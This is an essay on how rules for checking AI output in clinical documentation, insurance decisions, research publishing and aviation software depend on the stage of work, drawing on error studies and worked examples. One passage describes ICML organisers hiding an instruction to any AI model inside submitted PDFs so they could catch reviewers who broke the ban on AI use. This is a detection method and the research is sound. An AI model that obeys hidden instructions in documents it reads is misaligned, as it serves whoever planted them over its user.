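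In England, a maker's duties depend on which stage of the work the AI does, but clinicians have to check its output at every stage. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, organizations should make sure that users review and approve all output before anyone acts on it. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA sent in July 2026, makes users responsible for validating AI-generated information before they rely on it for patient care. This check applies to both transcripts and summaries.

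### What scribes leave out and make up

For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis to assess notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own appointments. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes over two months in 2024, and the physicians assessed 356 of them, usually on the day of the appointment. They rated each type of error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

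| Error in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where it rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real content wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had one. Omissions were the most common error, but invented content was about twice as likely to be dangerous. One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

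The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true number may be higher. They also counted anything they would have put in the note themselves, so the count probably includes some matters of taste. All 31 had volunteered to try the scribe, and most assessed fewer notes than Taylor and colleagues asked for.

Other studies report much lower error rates, partly because they count differently. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used both video and sound got 46 of 2,160 items (2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. At that rate, if each note contained 20 items and errors occurred at random, about a third of notes would contain at least one error. Taylor and colleagues found at least one fault in 32% of their notes, so the two results may be closer than they look. *Beyond human ears* adds that published rates of invented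 content, often 1–3%, vary with how researchers define it. A hospital comparing scribes should ask each supplier for errors per note.

Most of this research reports omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found them in the output of all six primary care scribes it compared. People leave things out too, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive care records. A rule that requires a check only on AI-written notes would miss these human omissions, just as checking only AI citations misses the cases that lawyers misread.

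Some errors are easy to catch because they make no sense. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe working in Dutch turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch for "plant care". The same clinic found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described their cancer treatment. A later reader would have little reason to doubt that line because it reads like a real instruction.

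Counting a doctor's edits doesn't show how carefully the doctor read. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data (14.9%) unchanged. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, since two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported faults. Individual physicians changed from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words on average, which could reflect different writing styles as well as different levels of care. A hospital could test how carefully its doctors read by planting errors in practice notes and seeing which ones they correct.

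### How a wrong entry spreads

Taylor and colleagues did not follow errors into later documents, but the MHRA's examples show how they could spread. One draft in the California study wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. If the doctor misses this, coding software can match the word "diabetes" to the code for diabetes, other software can add the condition to the patient's problem list, and a third program can repeat it in a referral letter. Where insurers pay by diagnosis code, the error can also reach the bill.

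Each program in this chain would have done its job correctly. Under the MHRA's guidance, none of them is a medical device, because each only reorganizes information for a clinician to confirm. The clinician who confirms the code will probably compare it with the note and find that they match. Only the first check, by the doctor who had been in the room, could have stopped the error.

AI can also introduce errors when it drafts requests to insurers. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* examined 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote to ask insurers to cover kidney patients' treatment. Only one contained a false statement, but six had incorrect diagnosis codes. The medical argument was sound in every letter, so a doctor who read mainly for that could easily miss an incorrect code.

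### Advice that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a different kind of rule to software that advises clinicians. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must work from medical information such as test results and treatment guidelines. It must also support the clinician's judgment without replacing it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

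The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what data and methods the software uses and how well it performed in testing. The output should also identify missing or corrupted patient information. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease from their weight, smoking and blood pressure can therefore avoid regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. Commenting on an earlier version of the guidance, National Law Review said the FDA might consider many health care settings "time-critical".

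Two programs used at the same stage of work can face different rules, depending on whether the doctor can check their recommendations. This is a better test than the stage alone, because a recommendation is less dangerous when the doctor can see its basis and has time to review it. But the condition applies to how the maker designs the software, and the guidance doesn't require the doctor to review anything.

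A randomized trial in Pakistan suggests that doctors who are free to question an AI's advice may still follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with advice from ChatGPT-4o that they could use or ignore. Half of the doctors saw the model's unaltered advice. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult their usual references.

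Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who saw the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages cover all six cases, so the gaps on the three with flawed advice were probably about twice as large.

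The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the advice was better than none. Advice from a current model would also be wrong much less than half the time. Software built to meet the FDA's fourth condition might also do better because it would show more of its reasons. But these doctors had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and knew that AI makes mistakes. A hospital that relies on the FDA's distinction should still measure how often its own doctors reject bad recommendations.

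### Messages to patients

California's rule on patient messages applies when AI is used at the drafting stage, but it also depends on the message's subject and whether a human reviewed it. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), usually called AB 3030, applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters are exempt even without review.

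AB 3030 lets a disclaimer substitute for human review, which makes sense as long as the review works. But the law does not define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review, so a nurse can send a draft without the disclaimer whether she spent five minutes comparing it with the patient's chart or only glanced at it.

The exemption could leave some patients worse off. Suppose a clinic uses AI to draft 1,000 messages, 30 of which contain a harmful error, and its reviewers catch half of those. Fifteen bad messages reach patients with no disclaimer. Without the review, all 30 would go out, each with a warning and a way to reach a person. The review still does more good unless the warning leads patients to question at least half of the bad messages. The clinic could get most of the benefit of both by keeping the contact instructions on reviewed messages.

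Without a disclaimer, patients probably can't reliably tell when AI wrote a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals evaluated replies to patients' messages, half from GPT-3.5 and half from doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI replies but only 50% of the doctors' replies. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may be harder to recognize.

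The law also does not cover AI use at earlier stages. If an AI summary of a patient's chart leaves out an abnormal test result, a doctor may read the summary, miss the result, and write the patient a reassuring message without AI help. That message needs no disclaimer, even though AI contributed to the error.

### Denials of care and decisions in therapy

California set a stricter rule for health insurers, which may assess whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars AI systems from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide against the patient. The ban on AI contains no reference to approvals, and the insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request. The law therefore puts the strictest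 duty on the decisions most likely to leave a patient without treatment.

SB 1120 also requires the professional to look at the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the circumstances of the case, which demands more than a signature. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) adds no minimum time for the review, but it repeats the law's requirements that insurers periodically review the software's performance and open the software to inspection.

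AI can still prepare the decision. SB 1120 lets AI assess a request if it uses the patient's own records as well as group data, and the text doesn't expressly stop the insurer's doctor from reading an AI summary in place of the records. Those records may also contain a scribe's mistakes. If a scribe left out the first drug a patient tried without success, the insurer's doctor could conclude that the patient should try it before a more expensive one. The denial would be wrong even though a human made it after considering the records, as the law requires.

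Illinois has the most explicit division into stages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which dates from 2025, sorts the work of licensed therapists into categories:

| Work | What the therapist may do with AI |
|---|---|
| Administrative support, such as scheduling and billing | Use it, while keeping full responsibility |
| Supplementary support, such as keeping records and therapy notes | Use it with full responsibility, and with the client's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
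| Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations | Use it only if the therapist reviews and approves the result |
| Independent therapeutic decisions, therapeutic conversation with clients, detecting emotions | Not allow it |

The act is weakest on therapy notes. It expressly requires review and approval of a treatment plan, but for notes it relies on the therapist's general responsibility. If an AI-written note leaves out a client's remark about having stopped their medication, a treatment plan that AI later drafts from the notes will not account for it, and the therapist may approve the plan because it fits the notes. The client's consent protects privacy but does not correct the omission.

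The ban on detecting emotions may be hard to reconcile with permission to write notes. A therapist's notes often record that a client seemed anxious or low. If an AI scribe writes this based on the client's tone of voice, it has arguably detected an emotion, but if it only repeats the client's own words, it probably hasn't. The act also excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so if a psychologist and a psychiatrist used the same software on similar patients, only the psychologist would have to follow these limits.

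### One missing allergy

An invented case shows which of these rules would require a check, and when. A patient in England tells her family doctor that penicillin once gave her a severe rash. The scribe leaves this out of the note. Three months later, hospital software drafts a summary from her record that also omits the allergy. A hospital doctor reads the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

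| Step | Check under the English guidance | Could it find the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe drafts the note | The family doctor reviews and approves it | Yes, if the doctor remembers the remark |
| Software drafts the summary | A clinician reviews and approves it | Not by comparing it with the record |
| The hospital doctor prescribes | The doctor validates AI-generated information before relying on it | Only by asking the patient or finding an older record |

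The guidance requires a check at every step, but later checks are likely to fail if the reviewer compares one incomplete document with another. Pharmacists in the 1995 Boston study missed allergies for much the same reason, as nobody had written them on the order. NHS England's guidance warns of incomplete documentation and automation bias, but it only tells users to review the output and doesn't name a source to compare it with.

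Prescribing software may not help either. Many programs warn a doctor who orders a drug to which the patient is allergic, and the FDA lists such warnings among the functions that can fall outside device regulation. The software compares the order with the allergies on record, so it would give no warning here. The FDA's advice to point out missing information would help if the allergy field were blank, but not if the scribe had written that the patient has no known allergies. The scribe in the study of simulated medication histories made that error, recording an allergy to prawns as "nil known".

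If the same thing happened in California, the rules described here would not require even the first check, because AB 3030 covers messages to patients, SB 1120 covers insurers, and the FDA's guidance covers software makers. The doctor's ordinary professional duties would still apply, as a lawyer's do when no court rule mentions AI.

A second check is worth adding if it can catch what the record omits. Suppose 1,000 patients each mention a drug allergy and the AI scribe omits 20 of these allergies from the record. The family doctors notice 15 of the omissions, which leaves 5. A second review that compares the summary with the record finds none of the 5, because the record omits them too. If the hospital doctor instead asks each patient about allergies and 80% answer correctly, only 1 omission remains. A rule for AI scribes could require the clinician to read the allergies, medicines and doses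 in the draft back to the patient before the appointment ends. This takes a minute or so and lets the patient point out anything missing.

### Review that depends on track record

A rule could also make the amount of review depend on how many patients the AI has already treated. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

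The AI decides what to prescribe throughout, so the stage of work never changes. Under the Illinois act, a therapist could not hand over such a decision, however well the AI performed. Under a rule based on track record, the duty can shrink as evidence accumulates, and in this example the short list of treatments limits the harm meanwhile. The first 100 patients have a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no prescription goes out without consent. Later patients may already be using the treatment when a physician finds a mistake.

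If the physician finds no errors among 100 patients, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only half, they double to about 6% and 1.2%. Regulators should therefore test the reviewing physicians with planted errors during the first phase, before anyone uses their findings to justify less review.

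The weekly sample also has to be large enough to find problems quickly. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, they would see a faulty one only about once every five or six weeks. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too slow for a drug that can kill someone who is allergic to it.

The rule also needs to specify which errors would bring back full review. It should cover software updates too, because results from the first 500 patients are weak evidence of how an updated model will perform. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA ask hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor scribes throughout the contract, including when the supplier updates the model. A regulator could apply the same principle to prescribing by restarting the count after any update that might change what the AI prescribes.

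## Rules for research and scientific publishing

Scientists use AI to search the literature, form hypotheses, analyze data, write papers and review each other's work. Journals and funders mostly respond by requiring disclosure, and whether a researcher has to disclose a use often depends on the stage of the work. A mistake in a published paper can spread at least as far as one in a medical record, because other researchers cite the paper, and some combine its results with those of similar studies to advise doctors.

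### What authors have to declare

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) asks researchers to name the AI tools they used "substantially". Reviewing the literature, interpreting data, finding gaps in existing research and developing hypotheses may count as substantial use, but basic editorial support doesn't. The guidelines, which aren't binding, also ask funders to have applicants declare substantial use.

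The Commission's rule on declaring AI use covers the early stages of research and exempts the final polishing, which makes sense if the aim is to show readers what could have changed the findings. Researchers remain responsible for checking all references and the content of AI summaries, whether or not they have to declare the AI use, since a summary can misdescribe a real paper.

Publishers disagree about whether authors must disclose using AI to polish their writing. Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that Elsevier exempts basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but wants authors to disclose substantive changes to sentence structure, organization or content. Springer Nature's earlier *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* had a broader exemption, for copy-editing that only improved readability, grammar or formatting, but its current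 *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to declare such editing. John Benjamins' *AI policy* also requires a declaration, and warns that AI editing can introduce errors or change the meaning, as the lawyer in *Noland* said had happened to his briefs.

An exemption for editing is also hard to apply. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) cautions that editors may struggle to tell an AI draft edited by a person from a person's draft edited by AI.

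*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) now sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing, formatting and cleaning data are green. Drafting summaries, comparing results with the literature and recommending statistical tests are amber, and a person has to verify the output. Fabricating data and delegating peer review to AI are red, meaning forbidden.

The policy's green uses are supposed to be reversible and verifiable, but data cleaning is neither unless the researcher keeps the original file. Suppose an AI tool deletes 12 of 200 patient records as duplicates, but four of them belonged to different people who shared a birthday. Every later analysis uses the wrong sample. The policy would be safer if it required researchers to check what the tool removed.

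*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), calls for transparency about AI "at any stage of the editorial process", from preparing a manuscript to reviewing it. The stage affects only where the disclosure goes. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authors should disclose AI help with writing in the acknowledgments, and AI use in data collection, analysis or figure generation in the methods section, where anyone trying to repeat the study would look. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances.

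| Rule | Polishing prose | Reviewing literature | Analyzing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Exempt if basic | Declare if substantial | Declare if substantial |
| Elsevier | Exempt for spelling, grammar and punctuation | Declare | Describe in methods |
| Springer Nature | Declare | Declare | Describe in methods |
| ICMJE | Declare in acknowledgments | Declare | Describe in methods |

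Few authors seem to comply with journals' rules on disclosing AI use. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2026) found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, and most of these policies required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast at those journals as at the rest. Of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI use. Readers therefore can't assume that a paper without a declaration was produced without AI.

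### What peer reviewers may ask AI to do

The Commission wants researchers to refrain from substantial AI use when they review papers. A reviewer may use AI to look up background information or clarify an occasional concept. Using it to draft the report or to help understand the main elements of the paper counts as substantial.

In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, let authors choose whether reviewers could use AI on their papers. Policy A banned it. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish the review, but not to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or write the review. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a paper's main argument would probably have complied with Policy B but broken the Commission's guideline. Policy B's distinction between understanding and summarizing is also narrow, since a reviewer who asks clarifying questions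 about each section will end up with something close to a summary.

To enforce Policy A, the organizers hid an instruction from human readers in every submitted PDF. It told any AI model to include two phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any particular pair was below one in ten billion. They found AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use none, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. The true number of violations is probably higher, because this method mostly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer unchanged.

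Proving that someone used AI is much easier than proving at which stage they used it. The hidden-phrase test suited a complete ban, where any AI use is a violation. Under Policy B, however, a reviewer could upload the PDF with permission and then ask the same model to polish the review, so the hidden phrases might appear in a review that followed the rules.

At ICLR, another machine-learning conference, the *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI to generate or edit part of a review to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. The organizers can compare the original with the final review and treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. These records give them better evidence than a declaration, although a reviewer who hides all AI use will not submit them.

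It is not yet clear which of these rules leads to better reviews. NeurIPS, a third conference in the field, designed an experiment for 2026 that could help answer this. It randomly assigns participating reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI, with AI and little guidance, or with AI and structured guidance.

### Enforcing a line between editing and writing

NeurIPS also has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026, NeurIPS allowed AI in the research behind these papers but required people to write the papers themselves, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes. This rule is almost the reverse of the Commission's. The track's chairs worried about attribution and about reviewers having to work out whether anyone had verified the text. Like court rules that cover only AI drafting, this rule would miss a source that a chatbot invented during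 research.

The chairs checked the 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether passages are AI-generated. They rejected 178 papers without an ordinary right of appeal and required proof that 123 others had followed the rule.

The researchers first tested whether Pangram, the detection program, could tell AI editing from AI writing. They had GPT-5.5 alter ten passages from papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the passages that the model had proofread, copy-edited or translated. It did flag text that the model had written from a one-sentence plan, and text whose argument the model had changed. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less.

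This suggests that software can distinguish heavy AI drafting from light editing. But even if none of ten edited passages triggers a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate for that kind of editing could be as high as about one in four. The chairs lowered the risk of wrongly rejecting a paper by acting mostly on papers in which Pangram flagged at least 80% of the passages.

*An analysis of AI generated content* points out that the AI-text detector Pangram measures writing style and can't directly show whether authors used AI elsewhere in their research. No comparable program exists for earlier stages such as literature review and data analysis. A rule about drafting is therefore easier to enforce than one about those stages, even where they matter more to the findings.

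Authors who appealed had to supply versions of the paper from before the AI edits, just after them, and at submission, and show that the edits added no new substance. An honest author who had overwritten the earlier drafts would have struggled to do this, so a journal that plans to ask for these versions should tell authors before they start writing.

### Fabricated references in published papers

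References to works that don't exist are the easiest AI errors to count in science, but the two largest audits produced very different totals. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the first in The Lancet. It found fabricated references in one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports a total of 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

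For the second audit, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before AI writing tools became common. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts papers before peer review, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. It was 1.91% on SSRN, a collection of working papers in social science and law.

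Both audits covered PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 fabricated references there in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably arises because the teams checked different sets of references. Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. Invented works have no genuine identifier, so they are likely to be concentrated in the excluded group. Zhao's estimate could be somewhat too high if real references became harder to match after 2022. Rule-writers should consider how each number was produced before using it.

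Three smaller audits examined conference papers one by one. *HalluCitation Matters* covered three language-processing conferences, and its researchers searched by hand for every title that a database couldn't match. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) used results from GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools and had its staff verify each suspected fake. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or mismatched records, so a person should confirm a fake before accusing anyone.

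| Audit | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers, 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, 2020 to August 2025 | An excess of 0.21% to 1.91% of references by August 2025 |
| *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) | 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 | About 300 papers with a fabricated reference |
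| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 100 fabricated references in 53 papers (1.1%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers | 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026 |

Nature reported that the share of papers at the language-processing conferences with a potentially fabricated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

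Existing checks catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't set out to check references. They also followed 2,241 papers from bioRxiv, a biology archive, to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the false references remained. If both rates applied to the same papers, about two-thirds of the false references would get past both checks. Peer review may keep out more false references than the second rate suggests, because that rate excludes papers that journals rejected. At NeurIPS, though, three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 affected papers.

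The audits don't show at which stage of the work the false references entered. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz's team attributes the delay partly to publication time at journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That can't explain the similar timing on arXiv, where papers appear without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause may be the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that supply citations. If so, many of the false references come from the literature search, and a rule about drafting would miss them.

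They also found more false references in papers whose style suggested AI writing. But authors who write with AI probably use it to search for sources too, so this doesn't show which stage introduced the errors.

Journals can check references without deciding whether oversight should depend on the stage AI touched. Topaz's team recommends that publishers automatically check every reference before peer review, which would be a rule based on the output. The check can't rely entirely on search engines, because some invented works now have Google Scholar entries, created when other papers cited them. Someone has to find the work itself. This still doesn't catch citations of real papers that don't support the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that those were the bigger problem.

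Editors also disagree about the penalty. Two former editors of leading medical journals want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health thinks the penalty should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees, noting that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of them. Checking references before publication would spare journals most of these decisions.

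### Summaries that claim too much

An AI summary can misrepresent a real study without inventing anything. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than those the researchers had drawn. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalizations.

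When a summary changes a finding, the change is often small. Suppose a trial reports that a drug reduced pain in 120 adults under 50, and the summary says that the drug reduces pain. A doctor who reads only the summary might prescribe it to a patient of 75. The summary's error is omitting the participants' ages, so anyone checking the reference would still find a real trial that showed a benefit.

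Asking the models to be accurate made them overgeneralize more, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates are out of date. The finding still supports the Commission's decision to count literature review as substantial and to make researchers check what summaries contain. A useful check would compare the population, effect size and limitations stated in the summary with those in the original paper.

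### One wrong sign in a systematic review

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question and often pools their results into one estimate. Its authors search for studies, screen them for eligibility, extract the numbers and assess each study's quality. The Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations treat these tasks separately, because a tool that is good at one may be poor at another. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce or support such reviews, endorsed RAISE in a joint statement in 2025. They ask authors to report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, and to be able to show that it doesn't undermine the review.

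AI may already be better than people at some of this work. Christian Cao and colleagues tested their own system, otto-SR, in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025). In screening, it kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers. At those rates, the system would miss about one of 40 eligible trials, and people would miss about seven. Readers of the finished review are unlikely to notice a missing trial.

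The system also extracted 93.1% of data items correctly, compared with 79.7% for people. The difference was smaller in a 2025 study by Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues, where 91% of items were right when AI extracted the data and a person verified it, compared with 89% when people did all the work. Human accuracy differs by about nine points between the two studies, so the choice of items and the scoring matter. At 93% accuracy, a review that needs 100 numbers would contain about seven wrong ones.

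In an invented example, five trials test a drug for high blood pressure. Each reports the average change in blood pressure compared with a placebo, in millimeters of mercury, so a negative number means that the drug worked. Each result has a standard error of 3. The last trial reports its result as "a reduction of 7", and the AI tool enters 7 instead of −7.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
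|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | −6 | −4 | −5 | −3 | −7 | −5.0 (−7.6 to −2.4) |
| Wrong sign | −6 | −4 | −5 | −3 | +7 | −2.2 (−4.8 to +0.4) |

With equal weights, the pooled effect is the average of the five results, so the wrong sign, which moves one result by 14 points, moves the average by 2.8. The interval now includes zero, so the authors conclude that the drug may not work. That conclusion would be wrong even if they wrote every sentence of the paper themselves, cited five real trials and reported the calculation correctly.

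An alert reader might notice that one trial contradicts the other four, and a standard statistical test for disagreement between trials would detect it (p = 0.015). If the tool had reversed the sign of trial 4 instead, the pooled effect would be −3.8, about a quarter too small, and the same test would probably not detect the disagreement (p = 0.14).

People made sign errors when extracting data before they had AI. In 2007, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues tried to reproduce results from 27 published meta-analyses, the statistical part of systematic reviews, by extracting the data from two trials in each. In ten of the meta-analyses, they could not reproduce the result for at least one of the two trials, and wrong signs were a common cause.

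Declaring in the methods section that AI extracted the data would tell readers where to look for errors but wouldn't correct them. A better rule would require a second person to check every number used in the pooled estimate against the original trial report, whether AI or a colleague extracted it. A meta-analysis of five trials may have only about 20 such numbers. Trials that the tool wrongly excluded need a different check, such as having a second reviewer screen a sample of the studies it rejected.

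### Asking authors about each stage

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. Human coauthors filled in a checklist on how much AI had contributed to four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analyzing the data, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four levels, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

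*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2026), written by the organizers, reports that people tended to contribute more to the hypothesis and experimental design, while AI did more of the analysis and writing. A single statement that the authors used AI would have hidden this difference. The difference also suggests that rules aimed at writing cover the stage researchers are quickest to hand over, which is not necessarily where the most damaging errors enter.

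The answers are self-reported estimates from authors who had chosen an unusual conference, so they are weak evidence about ordinary research. The checklist also counted background reading as part of hypothesis development, so it can't show how often AI found the sources. A journal that copies the checklist should list the literature search separately.

A further question, about the limitations authors had noticed in the AI, may be the most useful part for rule-writers. If journal editors asked authors which errors they had corrected at each stage, they would learn something about where errors enter the work as well as how AI was used.

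### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, software can check a proof no matter which stages of the work involved AI. A person or an AI system writes out a theorem and its full proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program at Lean's core verifies that every step follows from the ones before. If Lean accepts the proof, its correctness doesn't depend on whether AI suggested the idea, filled in the middle or wrote all of it.

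Lean catches nearly all faulty proof steps, so the number introduced earlier hardly affects how many survive. But it can't catch a wrongly stated theorem, because it can't compare the formal statement with what the mathematician meant.

A statement proved in Lean can differ from the mathematical claim it is meant to express. For example, Lean's standard library sets any number divided by zero equal to zero, so that every expression is defined. Someone could therefore claim that 1/n equals 0 for some number n, and Lean would accept a proof using n = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them and the proof is valid but worthless.

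A person who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and all the definitions it uses, and compare them with the mathematical claim they are meant to express. They should also have Lean list the assumptions behind the proof, which exposes any step left unproved. This can take far less time than reading the proof, since a half-page statement may have a proof of many thousands of lines. An oversight duty for machine-checked mathematics could consist mainly of this comparison, and it would be the same whichever stage AI touched.

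The rest of the article, including the introduction and references, still needs ordinary checks, because Lean verifies only the proof. Few other kinds of research have an equivalent tool. Rerunning a systematic review's calculations confirms the arithmetic but doesn't catch errors in the data, such as a wrong sign.

Who deserves credit for a proof remains in dispute, even when nobody doubts the theorem. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to record the stage at which AI was used, since it matters for credit whether AI had the central idea or only translated a finished argument into Lean. Medical journals that follow the ICMJE don't accept AI as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work, but readers can't tell from that rule how much AI contributed to a proof.

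## Rules for software

Programmers can test their code before anyone relies on it, which lawyers and doctors mostly can't do with their work. Tests miss some errors, so software projects also have rules about who must check AI-written code. The most developed rules based on workflow stage come from aviation, where engineers had to decide which programming tools to trust long before AI could write code.

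### How aviation decides which tools to trust

Companies that write software for aircraft usually follow a standard called DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration bases its guidance, *AC 20-115D* (2017), on this standard. The European regulator, EASA, has an equivalent, *AMC 20-115D*, which matches the American text as far as practicable. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers *tool qualification*, which means gathering evidence that a software tool does its job reliably.

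According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, a company must qualify a tool if it automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. The company can therefore either examine the tool or check its output.

The amount of evidence the company needs depends on the tool's role, which DO-178C sorts by three criteria, and on how much harm the aircraft software could do if it failed, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level D (minor). Together these determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

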